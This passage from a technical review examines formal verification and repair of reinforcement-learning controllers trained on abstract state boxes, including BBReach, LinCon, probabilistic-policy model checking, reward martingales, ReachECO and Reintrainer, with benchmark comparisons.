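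The deployed controller must also put each state in the same box as the verifier does, and rounding errors can prevent this at the boundaries. In standard double precision, 0.3 divided by 0.1 gives 2.9999999999999996. With $L_i = 0$ and $d_i = 0.1$, the formula for the abstraction layer would therefore put a state at 0.3 in the interval from 0.2 to 0.3, while a verifier that splits its sets at 0.3 would put it in the next one. The two boxes may have quite different actions. Both the controller and the verifier can avoid this problem by storing the boundaries as a list of numbers and comparing the state with them.

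### How well did BBReach do against other tools?

Tian and colleagues compared BBReach with *white-box* tools, which analyse the network's weights and activation functions. One of these tools, Verisig 2.0, uses Taylor models. They report that on a wide range of benchmarks, BBReach computed significantly tighter reachable sets in less time, and the controllers with an abstraction layer performed about as well as conventional ones.

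The rival tools ran on separately trained networks, not on BBReach's controllers. This was hard to avoid because Verisig 2.0 needs smooth functions, whereas an abstraction layer jumps at every boundary, and BBReach can't handle a conventional controller, whose action varies within a box. But it makes the tightness results hard to interpret, since two controllers for the same task can have very different reachable sets even if both tools compute them exactly.

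A system with one variable shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the starting states run from 0.9 to 1.1. If the first controller halves the state at every step, the true reachable set is about 0.0002 wide after ten steps. If the second reduces the state by only 10 per cent per step, the set is about 0.07 wide, or about 350 times as wide. Neither width includes any over-approximation. To tell how much of a computed set's width comes from the tool rather than the controller, one has to compare the set with simulated runs of the same controller. The simulated states all lie inside the true reachable set, so a computed set that fits closely around them can't be much too large.

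The speed advantage is easier to believe, at least for large networks, because a white-box tool has to push a set through every layer at every step, while BBReach needs only one ordinary evaluation of the network per box. Trainify, which also avoids the layer-by-layer analysis, barely slowed down on networks that made Verisig take many times longer. BBReach's running time depends instead on the number of pieces, which is determined by the box widths, the starting set and how far the dynamics spread it out.

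Kresse and colleagues, at other institutions, wrote their own implementation and tested it on a much longer task, in which a spacecraft must dock with a target while obeying a speed limit that gets stricter as it approaches. The state has four dimensions, and the computation needs more than 850 steps before every piece has arrived. One of their three controllers passed the check without any changes, and the check took about 23 minutes. At a 2025 competition for verification tools, no entrant certified this benchmark over 40 steps for the full starting region, which was smaller than theirs. The competition used a conventional controller, so here too the result depends on both the controller and the verifier.

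In a navigation task with a small car, the same program could not verify safety because the set of reachable states it computed touched the unsafe set at the third step, yet 1,000 simulated runs showed no violation. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the simulations missed a rare collision or the computed set was too large.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, by Zhang, Ruan and Xu, offers a way around the limits of white-box tools that doesn't require training on boxes. Like Tian's group, they object that existing tools support only some activation functions or accumulate large errors over time. Their tool, DeepNNC, uses Lipschitzian optimisation, which relies on a limit on how fast a function can change. For example, if a network's output changes by at most 2 per unit of input and is 0.3 at the centre of an interval 0.1 wide, it can't exceed 0.4 anywhere in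 the interval. This works for controllers whose action varies from state to state, but the bound is always somewhat loose. Inside one of BBReach's boxes the action is constant, so one evaluation gives it exactly.

### What BBReach gains and loses against Trainify

Following pieces instead of whole boxes removes some of the spurious loops that occur in Trainify. One example is the mountain car box whose arrow to itself remains however finely the box is split by position. A reachability computation doesn't need to split this box further, because the part of the set still inside it gets slower at every step, and none is left after 19 steps, provided no other piece has entered the box in the meantime.

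BBReach can therefore prove safety and also some liveness properties, if they have a deadline. If every piece has entered the goal by step 200, every real run reaches the goal within 200 steps. This is stronger than Trainify's AF formula, which sets no time limit. But if a single piece never arrives, the result is inconclusive, even if that piece contains only states that merging added.

A safety proof can sometimes cover an unlimited number of steps. If all states in the set at step $k + 1$ were already in the set at step $k$, the system can never leave that set, and a check of the first $k + 1$ steps covers all later ones. In the cruise-control tests by Kresse and colleagues, every run reached such a fixed point within 200 steps. Trainify can prove safety for unlimited steps without first reaching a fixed point, because its graph is finite and the model checker searches all of it.

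Trainify can also check a wider range of requirements. One example is the rule that whenever the car touches the left-hand end of its track, it must later get past position 0.45. A model checker can check this by following the arrows from every node at the left-hand end, but a list of reachable sets, one per time step, doesn't show which states lead to which later ones. A designer could run a new analysis from the left-hand end, but would have to set up such runs by hand for each such rule.

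Which approach is faster can depend on the task. BBReach doesn't build and search a graph, but it may return to the same box at many steps with a slightly different piece each time, whereas Trainify processes each box once. BBReach probably saves more time by using larger boxes, which require fewer splits, than by avoiding the graph. It can compute a precise set from these larger boxes, while Trainify often needs very small ones to make its graph precise enough for a proof.

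BBReach has no refinement loop, so if the check fails, the designer has to choose narrower intervals, train a new controller and run the analysis again, without a counterexample to show which part of the state space needs narrower intervals. Narrowing a uniform grid also adds boxes everywhere, including where the controller was already safe. Wide intervals reduce the computation the analysis needs, but the controller then has to use one action for states that may need quite different ones.

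## Must every state in a region get the same action?

A controller with one action per box needs small boxes wherever the best action changes quickly, which increases the computation needed for verification. If the best action varies smoothly, the error of a constant action shrinks in proportion to the width of the box. Halving the error means halving the width in every dimension, which multiplies the number of boxes by 16 in a four-dimensional system and by 4,096 in a twelve-dimensional one. A linear rule can follow the slope of the best action, so its error shrinks with the square of the width. Halving that error takes only four times as many boxes in four dimensions and 64 times as many in twelve.

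### A linear rule for each box

In 2023 Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, replaced the constant action with a linear one. In box $B$, the controller computes

$$a = b(B) + c_1(B)\,x_1 + \dots + c_n(B)\,x_n.$$

The network receives only the bounds of $B$, through the same abstraction layer as in BBReach, and outputs the coefficients $b, c_1, \dots, c_n$. The exact state $(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is used only in the final formula, so all states in a box share the same coefficients but can get different actions. If every $c_i$ is zero, they all get the same action. A system with $m$ control inputs needs $m(n+1)$ coefficients per box.

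Their running example has two variables, with $\dot x_1 = x_2 - x_1^3$ and $\dot x_2 = a$, and the controller has to steer both from between 0.7 and 0.9 to a target region around zero. Four boxes, each 2 wide in both dimensions, cover the state space. For the box where both variables are positive, the trained network gave roughly

$$a = -0.30 - 1.90\,x_1 - 1.94\,x_2.$$

This action ranges from about −3.0 to −3.8 over the starting region, whereas a constant controller would have to use one value for the whole box.

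The action can still jump at a border between boxes. At $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the rule above gives −1.27 and the rule for the box to the left gives −1.14, a jump of 0.13. With boxes of this size, a controller that approximated the same slope using one constant action per box would jump by about 3.8 from one box to the next.

### One rule in place of ten boxes

A one-variable system shows where the saving comes from. Suppose the next state is $x + a$, and the controller must bring every state between −1 and 1 to within 0.1 of zero in one step. The linear rule $a = -x$ needs only one box, because it takes every state exactly to zero.

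A constant action moves all states in a box by the same distance, so two states that start 0.3 apart stay 0.3 apart. To fit inside a target 0.2 wide, a box can be at most 0.2 wide, so ten boxes are needed. A target ten times narrower would take 100 boxes, or 10,000 for two such variables, while one linear rule per variable would still be enough.

Constant actions can work with fewer boxes if the controller has more time. Two are enough if it pushes 0.1 to the left from positive states and 0.1 to the right from negative ones. The slowest states then need nine steps, and most states keep crossing zero afterwards.

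### How training finds the coefficients

Tian and colleagues train the network with DDPG, the algorithm for continuous actions that Jin and colleagues also used. DDPG trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring, and adjusts the controller's weights to raise that estimate. If a slightly larger action would raise the critic's estimate at the state (0.8, 0.5), the gradients with respect to $b$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are in the proportion 1 : 0.8 : 0.5, and backpropagation uses them to compute the gradients for the network's weights. The training algorithm needs no changes, because the controller still takes in a state and outputs an action.

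The method needs continuous actions, so it doesn't suit tasks where the controller chooses from a short list of actions. For CartPole, Tian and colleagues rewrote the standard task with continuous-time equations and a reward that falls steadily as the pole tilts.

The formula can also produce actions outside the allowed range. If a motor can deliver only forces between −1 and 1, any value beyond those limits has to be clipped, and the rule is then no longer linear throughout the box. The verifier would have to treat the states where clipping occurs as extra regions.

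### Verifying the system without bounding the network

After training, a program runs the network once per box and records the coefficients of that box's linear rule. This took less than 0.05 seconds in the experiments. The verifier then doesn't need the network, because the linear rules give exactly the same action as the network in every state.

Tian and colleagues then write the closed loop as a hybrid automaton with a single mode, in which the system follows its differential equations while the action stays constant and a clock runs. In the running example, each control period ends when the clock reaches 0.2. One of four transitions then fires, depending on which box contains the state. It sets the action to the value of that box's linear formula and restarts the clock. They prove that this automaton is equivalent to the original system by comparing the two one period at a time. Both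 compute the same action from the same state and follow the same equations until the next decision, so they always pass through the same states.

Existing tools for hybrid automata can analyse this model, and the group's tool, LinCon, uses Flow\*. The model does not approximate the network, but Flow\* still over-approximates the solutions of the differential equations and has to split any set of states that spans several boxes.

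With a linear rule, the verifier has to keep track of how the action depends on the state, which makes this part of verification harder than with a constant action, where plain intervals are often good enough. In the one-variable system, $x$ and $a = -x$ both range from −1 to 1, so adding their intervals gives −2 to 2, although the true next state is always 0. Flow\* tracks the dependence with Taylor models, in which $x + a$ becomes $x - x$ and cancels.

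Other researchers train an ordinary network first and then fit a simpler controller, such as a decision tree, to imitate it. Tian and colleagues object that the tree and the network are not equivalent, so a proof about the tree doesn't carry over to the network. A designer could avoid this problem by deploying the tree, but it might earn less reward than the network. In LinCon, reinforcement learning optimises the rules themselves, so the controller being verified is the same one that was trained.

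### Reward, noise and number of boxes

Tian and colleagues tested eight tasks, including B1, B2, Tora and CartPole from the Trainify experiments. The reward curves of the linear-rule controllers, averaged over five training runs, closely followed those of conventional networks. Training took 30 per cent longer on B1, 20 per cent longer on B2, 6 per cent longer on CartPole and 11 per cent longer on QUAD, a quadrotor drone with a twelve-dimensional state.

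They also trained ten controllers of each kind per task and added 100 different levels of random noise to the states the controllers read. Reward fell about equally fast for both kinds. In a similar test, Jin and colleagues had reported a small advantage for boxes with a constant action. Linear rules probably lack this advantage because any change in the reading changes the action, even within a box.

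To compare linear rules with constant actions, Tian and colleagues started with one box and added more until the controller reached a preset reward:

| Task | State dimensions | Boxes with linear rules | Boxes with constant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| CartPole | 4 | 16 | 254 |
| QUAD | 12 | 1 | 412 |

These numbers are needed for good control, but a proof may require different ones. In the 2021 experiments, a CartPole grid fine enough for good control still failed its check.

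On B1 and QUAD, a single box covers the whole state space, so the network receives the same input and returns the same coefficients at every step. The trained controller is therefore one linear formula, with three coefficients for B1 and 39 for QUAD, which has three control inputs.

### LinCon against Polar and Verisig 2.0

Tian and colleagues tested LinCon on 26 combinations of task and network and verified all of them. They also trained conventional controllers for the same combinations and tried to verify those with Verisig 2.0 and with Polar, a newer tool that combines two kinds of polynomial approximation. Polar verified 20 and Verisig nine. Twelve of Verisig's failures were on ReLU networks, which it doesn't support. The table shows some of the times, all measured on a single processor core. Tanh is an S-shaped activation function.

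| Task | Network | LinCon | Polar | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 × 20, ReLU | 2.11 s | 3 s | Not supported |
| B1 | 3 × 100, tanh | 2.28 s | 125 s | 413 s |
| B5 | 4 × 200, ReLU | 3.29 s | 49 s | Not supported |
| B5 | 4 × 200, tanh | 3.29 s | 157 s | 1,443 s |
| Tora | 4 × 100, tanh | 1.75 s | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| CartPole | 3 × 64, tanh | 151 s | Did not finish | Did not finish |
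| QUAD | 3 × 64, tanh | 1,054 s | Did not finish | Did not finish |

LinCon's largest speedup was on the B5 network with tanh neurons, where it was 438 times faster than Verisig. With 20 cores, Verisig still needed 191 seconds, 58 times as long as LinCon. Polar came closest to LinCon on the small ReLU networks for B1 and B4, where it took about 1.4 times as long. On the small ReLU network for Tora, it took 19 times as long.

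LinCon's advantage in tightness varied more. On B2 and Tora, LinCon's sets stayed close to the simulated runs of the controller it analyzed, while Polar's reached far beyond the simulated runs of its controller. On B1, B3, B4 and B5, all three tools produced similarly tight sets. Tian and colleagues show these comparisons only as plots.

In a separate test, Verisig's sets became much too large on every task except B4 when conventional networks were initialised with larger weights. It is therefore hard to predict from a network's size whether Verisig's analysis will succeed. LinCon avoids this particular error because it never propagates sets through the weights.

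The experiments don't compare LinCon with a linear controller trained directly, without a network. On tasks where one box is enough, such a controller could represent the same rules as LinCon, and Flow\* could verify it just as quickly. The network may help the training algorithm find good coefficients, but the experiments don't test this.

### What did the twelve-dimensional proof cover?

QUAD is the largest system in this line of work, and the property it has to satisfy is modest. The drone has to climb until its altitude, the third state variable, exceeds 0.6. The first six variables start between 0.35 and 0.4, and the other six start at exactly zero. The specification has no unsafe region, so it doesn't limit how far the drone drifts or tilts on the way up, and it doesn't require the drone to stay above 0.6 afterwards.

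LinCon computed 15 control steps in 1,054 seconds, while Polar and Verisig completed two steps of their own controllers within a two-hour limit. Tian and colleagues repeated the test with three more controllers. Each time, LinCon computed more than ten steps in about 1,000 seconds, while Polar completed only a few steps in twelve hours.

The comparison is strong evidence for choosing a simple controller when one is adequate. It is weaker evidence that the abstraction scales to twelve dimensions, because one box was enough to control QUAD and the state space apparently never had to be divided. Cutting each dimension in half once would produce 4,096 boxes, and sets that cross many borders would split repeatedly.

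It is unclear what LinCon proved for CartPole. Tian and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the pole within 0.2 radians of upright, but their table of settings gives the unsafe region as a cart velocity between 26 and 29 with the pole within 0.2 radians of upright, which may be a misprint. The starting set is also tiny, with the pole's angle between 0.02 and 0.021 radians and the other three variables fixed at 0.02.

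### Policies that choose actions at random

So far each state has had exactly one action, even if the action varied within a box. PPO and some other algorithms train *probabilistic* policies, which assign a probability to every action and draw one at random at each step, so a single starting state has many possible paths. An ACTL safety formula fails if any sequence of draws leads to an unsafe state, however unlikely, so a useful guarantee has to bound the probability of failure instead.

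Checking only the most likely action in each state can give the wrong answer. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a policy for a simplified version of Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall while objects fall. The probability of ever being hit was 0 if the player always took the most likely action, but 1 if the player sampled actions from the policy's learned probabilities. In a road-crossing game, the probability of reaching the other side was 0.7 either way.

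The chance of failure grows with the number of steps. A policy with a 0.1 per cent risk of failure at every step has about a 63 per cent chance of failing within 1,000 steps, and will almost certainly fail if it runs forever.

Gross and Spieker compute such probabilities by querying the policy in every state it can reach. In their example, the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a particular next state with probability 0.2, so that transition gets a probability of 0.06. A model checker then combines the transition probabilities into a probability for whole runs. The method works for networks of any size, but only if the states are discrete, because a continuous system would need infinitely many queries.

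### Interval Markov decision processes

In 2022 Bacci and Parker published a method for verifying policies with continuous states after ordinary training. They group states into regions, but the policy's probabilities vary within each region. A policy might brake with probability 0.97 in one corner of a region and 0.99 in another. They therefore label the transition with the range from 0.97 to 0.99, which makes the model an *interval Markov decision process*. To find an upper bound on the risk, a solver uses the worst value in every range.

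According to Gross and Spieker, Bacci and Parker compute the ranges by analysing the network with mixed-integer linear programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, these variables can represent whether each neuron is switched on. The regions are polyhedra with sides in a fixed set of directions, which can fit slanted borders better than boxes can. Where the ranges are too wide, the method refines the regions, guided by samples of the policy's behaviour. Gross and Spieker note that this approach doesn't scale well to networks with many layers and neurons.

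The imprecision from wide ranges accumulates over time. Suppose the car in the example fails whenever it doesn't brake, and otherwise stays in the same region. In the worst case in the range, the risk is 3 per cent per step, so the bound over ten steps is 26 per cent. If the car stays in the corner where it brakes with probability 0.99, the true risk over those ten steps is under 10 per cent.

### Training a probabilistic policy on boxes

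Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this source of uncertainty in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* by training the policy on boxes, which they call *decision units*. All states in a unit get the same action probabilities, so one ordinary query to the network returns the exact probabilities for the whole unit. If the policy brakes with probability 0.98 throughout the box in the example, the risk over ten steps is a single figure, 18 per cent, instead of a range.

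Some uncertainty remains because the next state depends on where in the box the system is. Suppose the policy coasts with probability 0.2, and coasting is safe from the left half of a box but leads to an unsafe state from the right half. The risk for any one car is either 0 or 0.2. A *Markov decision process* can represent this because it allows both random steps and choices with no known probability. The model checker assumes the worst case for each such choice and returns 0.2, an upper bound on the risk for every car in the box.

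Yang and colleagues build a Markov decision process of this kind and compute two types of upper bound on the probability of becoming unsafe. They also reuse abstract states, based on the decision units, when they build the model. Reuse matters because every possible draw creates another branch. With two actions per state, 20 steps produce about a million action sequences, and if each led to a new abstract state, the model would soon be too large to check.

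A bound of 0.05 would guarantee that the policy fails at most one time in 20 within the chosen number of steps, provided the model's equations are right. A bound near 1 would be almost uninformative, since the real risk could still be small. Yang and colleagues report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the best existing method, with less computation. As with BBReach, part of the improvement may come from the policy itself.

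### Noisy sensors

A controller with one fixed action per box also behaves randomly if it reads its state from a noisy sensor. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses boxes to calculate how this noise affects the total reward, and tests both conventional controllers and controllers trained on abstract states.

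Boxes make the probability of each action easy to compute. For example, if a car is 19 m behind another and its sensor error is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2 m, the reading lies between 17 and 21 m. If two boxes meet at 20 m, the controller takes the lower box's action with probability 3/4 and the upper box's with probability 1/4. The average of any quantity after the next step is then a sum of two terms, one for each action, weighted by its probability. A conventional controller's action may be different for every reading, so Zhi and colleagues divide the noise into small cells and use interval arithmetic to bound the result for each cell.

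They use these averages to check a certificate, a function $h$ of the state. If $r(s)$ is the reward for the next step and $s'$ is the random next state, the certificate must satisfy

$$r(s) + \mathbb{E}[h(s')] \le h(s)$$

in every state where the run hasn't ended. The reward collected so far plus $h$ of the current state then never rises on average. If $h$ is at least $K$ wherever a run can end, the expected total reward from $s_0$ is at most $h(s_0) - K$. Reversing the inequality gives a lower bound. The theorem also requires that runs end after a finite number of steps on average, which Zhi and colleagues check beforehand with an existing method.

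For example, let a car advance one square per step and receive a reward of −1 each time, but let noise keep it in place one time in five. With $n$ squares left, $h = -1.25n$ satisfies the condition exactly, since

$$-1 + 0.8 \times (-1.25)(n-1) + 0.2 \times (-1.25n) = -1.25n.$$

With 80 squares to go, the expected reward is therefore −100, compared with −80 without noise.

Zhi and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as $h$ and check it on a grid of states. If the check fails somewhere, they add the failing states to the training data, make the grid finer and train $h$ again. Trainify has a similar loop, but Zhi and colleagues leave the controller unchanged and retrain only the certificate $h$.

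They tested mountain car, CartPole, B1 and B2. The certified bounds closely enclosed the average rewards from simulations with 200 runs per starting state. In all eight comparisons they list for CartPole and B1, training and checking a certificate was 2.5 to 35 per cent faster for controllers trained on boxes. This gain is small compared with LinCon's speedups, probably because most of the time is spent training $h$, which both kinds of controller require.

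The check covers only grid points, and the theorem that extends it to the states in between assumes a limit on how fast the controller's action can change. A controller with constant boxes has no such limit, because its action jumps at every border, so the theorem doesn't cover it. This leaves a gap in the argument for boxes. A version of the theorem based on the noise might work, since the noise smooths out the jumps on average. For example, moving the car from 19 to 19.1 m changes the probability of the upper box's action only from 0.25 to 0.275.

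## What else can be done when a controller fails its check?

When a check fails, Trainify splits boxes and retrains the controller, which can replace safe actions with unsafe ones. Kresse and colleagues avoid this by keeping the trained controller and replacing its actions only in certain boxes. Their method, ReachECO, is named after the engineering change orders that chip designers use to patch a finished circuit. Other researchers use verification to adjust the reward, train a certificate alongside the controller, or decide where the controller needs a safety monitor.

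### States that are already lost

In the cruise-control benchmark, the controller sets a relative acceleration ten times per second and can brake at up to 100 m/s², about ten times what a road car manages. Under full braking, two cars with relative velocity $v$ get closer by another $v^2/200$ metres before they stop closing. If the gap $p$ is no larger than that, a collision is unavoidable. The losing set therefore consists of all states in which the cars are closing and

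$$p \le \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 100}.$$

At 20 m/s, the cars need a gap of more than 2 m. Suppose the gap is 3.9 m and the controller coasts, reducing it to 1.9 m a tenth of a second later. If the controller coasts again, the cars collide during the next step. Full braking at 1.9 m avoids a collision during that step, but leaves the cars 0.4 m apart and still closing at 10 m/s, which requires a gap of more than 0.5 m. Full braking at 3.9 m would have prevented the collision with 1.9 m to spare.

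With this formula, a designer could repair the controller by replacing every action that leads into the losing set. Most systems have no such formula, so ReachECO can start with only the unsafe states and add losing states as it finds them.

### Searching backwards for an earlier action

ReachECO computes reachable sets forwards, as BBReach does, until a piece of the set fails the safety check. It then proceeds as follows:

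1. Look for a different action that keeps the failing piece safe for one step.
2. If there is none, go back to the piece it came from and look for an action that allows two safe steps. Keep going back, requiring one more safe step each time, until the search succeeds or reaches the starting states.
3. Choose new actions for all the affected boxes together.
4. Resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

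For the car at 3.9 m, ReachECO first changes the action at 1.9 m to full braking, because that prevents a collision for one step. The forward computation then arrives at 0.4 m, where every action fails. ReachECO goes back to 1.9 m, where no action allows two safe steps, and then to 3.9 m, where it changes the action to full braking because that allows three.

A piece of the reachable set can have several successors, and the controller must be able to keep all of them safe. For a piece $B_0$, the search therefore has to establish a statement of the form

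$$\exists a_0\;\, \forall B_1\;\, \exists a_1\;\, \forall B_2 \;\dots$$

where $B_1$ stands for any piece that can follow $B_0$ under action $a_0$, and so on. Every step must avoid the unsafe states, including between decisions. This is like a game in which the controller chooses the actions and an opponent chooses among the possible successors. With 11 actions to choose from, a search 11 steps deep could involve about 285 billion action sequences.

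The losing set shortens many of these searches. If every available action takes a piece entirely into known losing states, that piece is losing too, and ReachECO adds it to the set. It can then reject any action that leads there without searching further ahead. In tests with starting gaps of up to 30 m, building the set this way reduced the average time for repair and verification from 163 to 29 seconds. A partial losing set computed in advance reduced it to 11 seconds, and the exact set reduced it to 3.

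### One action for each box

Repairs that work separately can conflict. Suppose a box in front of an obstacle contains one car that can only get past on the left and another that can only get past on the right. The controller has a single action for the whole box, so it can't save both. ReachECO keeps every safe continuation its search finds, so that there are more options for a constraint solver to choose from when repairs conflict.

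Let $w_{q,a}$ be 1 if box $q$ gets action $a$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_v$ be 1 if a piece $v$ in one of the searches has to be kept safe. If $A_v$ contains the actions found safe for that piece and $q(v)$ is its box, the solver must satisfy

$$\sum_a w_{q,a} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad y_v \Rightarrow \bigvee_{a \in A_v} w_{q(v),a}.$$

Every piece where a search began has $y_v = 1$, and choosing an action for a piece sets $y$ to 1 for all its successors. The solver searches for a solution close to the original controller. Finding the smallest repair is NP-complete even for games on finite graphs, so the solver stops after 60 seconds and accepts the best solution found so far.

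If no combination works, ReachECO moves conflicting repairs another step back. For example, an earlier turn might send the two cars into different boxes. ReachECO returns "unknown" only when it has gone back to the starting states without finding a solution.

The repaired controller adds a correction $\Delta_q$ to the original output in each repaired box:

$$\pi'(x) = \pi_0(x) + \sum_q g_q(x)\,\Delta_q,$$

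where $g_q(x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in box $q$ and 0 otherwise. Everywhere else, the output stays exactly the same. The controllers are Boolean circuits, so the correction is a small extra circuit that works in parallel with the original and adds no delay.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove that a controller returned by ReachECO is safe, meaning that no run from the starting states enters the unsafe set within the chosen number of steps, or ever if the reachable set has stopped growing. The proof is simple because the final controller has to pass the ordinary forward check. A poor choice of repairs can therefore waste time but can't lead to a false proof of safety, though an error in the bounds on the dynamics could. The researchers say they first derived their bounds on the motion between decisions with help from generative AI and reviewed all such work.

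They also prove that the procedure ends. With finitely many boxes and actions, there are only finitely many possible controllers, and each failure adds a constraint that rules out the current one. ReachECO drops a constraint only to replace it with one that begins at the starting states, and it never drops those, so it can't cycle forever. No one has proved as much for Trainify. The proof gives no useful limit on running time, however, because with 6,724 boxes and 11 replacement actions, the number of possible controllers has more than 7,000 digits.

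The third theorem, *relative completeness*, is that ReachECO finds a choice of actions for the existing boxes that passes the check if one exists. For this to hold, the search must try every action, or at least the actions of one passing controller, and the constraint solver must not run out of time. Kresse and colleagues call the exhaustive version "largely aspirational" because there may be too many actions to try.

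An answer of "unknown" can mean that no controller is safe, or that the boxes are too large, the bounds too loose or the list of actions too short. Trainify might fix boxes that are too large by splitting them, but ReachECO never splits a box. However, ReachECO stops when the starting states include one that is already lost, whereas Trainify would keep refining.

### Cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise-control controllers, which collided in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time. The starting states covered about 96 per cent of the part of the safe region where the cars are getting closer and are less than 100 m apart.

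When ReachECO was given only the unsafe set, repair and verification took 19 seconds on average. In this test, full braking was the only replacement action it tried, so the designer had already supplied the right remedy. With 11 actions to choose from, the searches were too deep to be feasible at this range.

With the exact losing set, the average fell to 2 seconds. The controllers repaired with this knowledge had no collisions in simulation, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The typical standard deviation between runs fell from about 2,500 to about 40. Since a collision deducts 2,000 points, most of the earlier shortfall in reward probably came from the runs that failed.

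The researchers compared ReachECO with four other ways of repairing a controller. Two alternate between verifying the controller and retraining it on the failures. One verifies with BBReach and the other with NCubeV, a verifier for ReLU networks. The third uses REASSURE, which adds small patch networks where NCubeV finds a failure. The fourth, STLGym, turns the safety requirement into a reward and continues training. In the table, actions range from −1 to 1.

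| Method | Knows the losing set | Certified | Time | States with a changed action | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| BBReach and retraining | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| NCubeV and retraining | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| NCubeV and REASSURE | Yes | Not checked | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, braking only | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
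| STLGym | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

Retraining with BBReach also produced certified controllers, but it changed the action almost everywhere, as expected with shared weights. The percentages count even tiny changes, so the mean change is more informative, and by that measure retraining with NCubeV did as well as ReachECO. But the ReLU network used with NCubeV collided less often to begin with, in 12.7 per cent of runs, compared with an average of 25 per cent for the circuits.

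REASSURE made the smallest changes, but NCubeV can't handle the patched network, so there is no proof that it is safe. None of the five controllers trained with STLGym avoided all collisions in simulation.

### Spacecraft docking and a small car

In the docking task, Docking2D, the speed limit is 0.41 m/s at 100 m from the target and falls to about 0.2 m/s near it. ReachECO tried replacement actions from a simple backup controller that steers towards the target at 0.15 m/s. It certified three controllers over more than 850 steps, in 0.25, 0.38 and 1.09 hours.

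The first controller had never broken the limit in simulation, but needed changes in five boxes before it passed. The second passed unchanged. The third had broken the limit in about 24 per cent of simulated runs from the starting region. ReachECO changed only 3,309 of its roughly 689 million boxes, but the patch was almost as large as the controller's own circuit because it has to recognise each repaired box. Patching every box from which the spacecraft could break the limit, whether or not the spacecraft ever reaches that box, would have taken a circuit at least 18 times as large as this patch.

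In the navigation task Car2D, BBReach's computed set touched an obstacle even though 1,000 simulated runs had shown no failure. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing the steering in 39 of 40,000 boxes, some of which simulated runs almost never visit. The repaired controller has been proved safe. The original may have been unsafe, since 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

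The proof doesn't always show that a controller reaches its goal. A run that never gets there still passes if it avoids the unsafe states for the chosen number of steps. In Docking2D, every piece of the reachable set ended up at the goal, so the computation also shows that the controller docks.

Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that deep searches can require too much computation when a mistake's consequences appear much later. Their bounds on the dynamics are fairly coarse and written separately for each benchmark. The method also requires a controller with one action per box, and none of the tasks has more than four dimensions.

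### Turning a failed check into a penalty

Trainify's loop leaves the reward unchanged, even if breaking a rule earns more. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, address this with Reintrainer, which changes the reward after a failed check. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who trained probabilistic policies on boxes.)

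Reintrainer first measures how far the controller is from meeting the requirement. Suppose the network's output must be above 0 for every positive input. If the check fails, Reintrainer runs a binary search over weaker limits. It might find that the output always stays above −5, a gap of 5. After more training, the gap might shrink to 2.

During the next round of training, the controller receives a penalty whenever it breaks the rule. The penalty depends on the gap and on how far the state is from the edge of the region where the rule applies. For example, one of the mountain car rules forbids pushing left when the position is between −0.6 and −0.4 and the car is moving right at 0.03 or more, so pushing left at −0.5 receives a larger penalty than pushing left at −0.41. The distance from the edge gives more weight to variables that affect the network's output more strongly.

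Yang and colleagues argue that these penalties don't change which controllers are optimal, based on a theorem about extra rewards of the form $\gamma\psi(s') - \psi(s)$, where $\psi$ depends only on the state. But a penalty for a forbidden action also depends on the action, so the theorem doesn't seem to apply. If it did, a rule-breaking controller that was optimal without the penalties would still be optimal with them, which would defeat their purpose.

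A test on the pendulum gives some support for varying the size of the penalty. Over 20 training runs per version, the mean reward was −144.8 with the full method and −153.7 with a fixed penalty. Training without a penalty gave −146.5, which is too close to the full method's result to show a difference.

### Is Trainify as inefficient as its critics claim?

Yang and colleagues criticise methods that alternate training and verification, including Trainify, for spending a long time on verification and then learning from a single counterexample. The second criticism doesn't apply to Trainify, which splits every box where a formula fails. Whether the first applies depends on the task. Jin and colleagues report that checking took 2 to 8 per cent of each Trainify round for the smaller mountain car network, but more than 70 per cent for both Tora networks.

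Yang and colleagues ran Trainify as a baseline with its original settings on all six tasks. On three of them, they also tried settings tuned for conventional training. The table shows the results with the original settings. Reintrainer's controllers satisfied the required property in every case.

| Task | Reintrainer's time | Trainify's time | Reintrainer's training steps | Trainify's training steps | Did Trainify's controller pass? |
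|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 878 s | 443 s | 100,000 | 630,000 | No |
| CartPole | 192 s | 153 s | 75,000 | 180,000 | No |
| Pendulum | 809 s | 5,923 s | 17,000 | 800,000 | Yes |
| B1 | 84 s | 304 s | 38,000 | 77,000 | Yes |
| B2 | 140 s | 25 s | 48,000 | 14,000 | Yes |
| Tora, 3 × 100 | 491 s | 716 s | 9,600 | 140,000 | No |
| Tora, 3 × 200 | 751 s | 797 s | 9,600 | 150,000 | No |

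Trainify was faster on three tasks. It took half as long on mountain car and less than a fifth as long on B2, though Yang and colleagues describe it as "only slightly faster" on all three. Their criticism is stronger for training steps, since Trainify needed more of them on every task except B2. Steps matter most when each one has to run on a real machine instead of a simulator.

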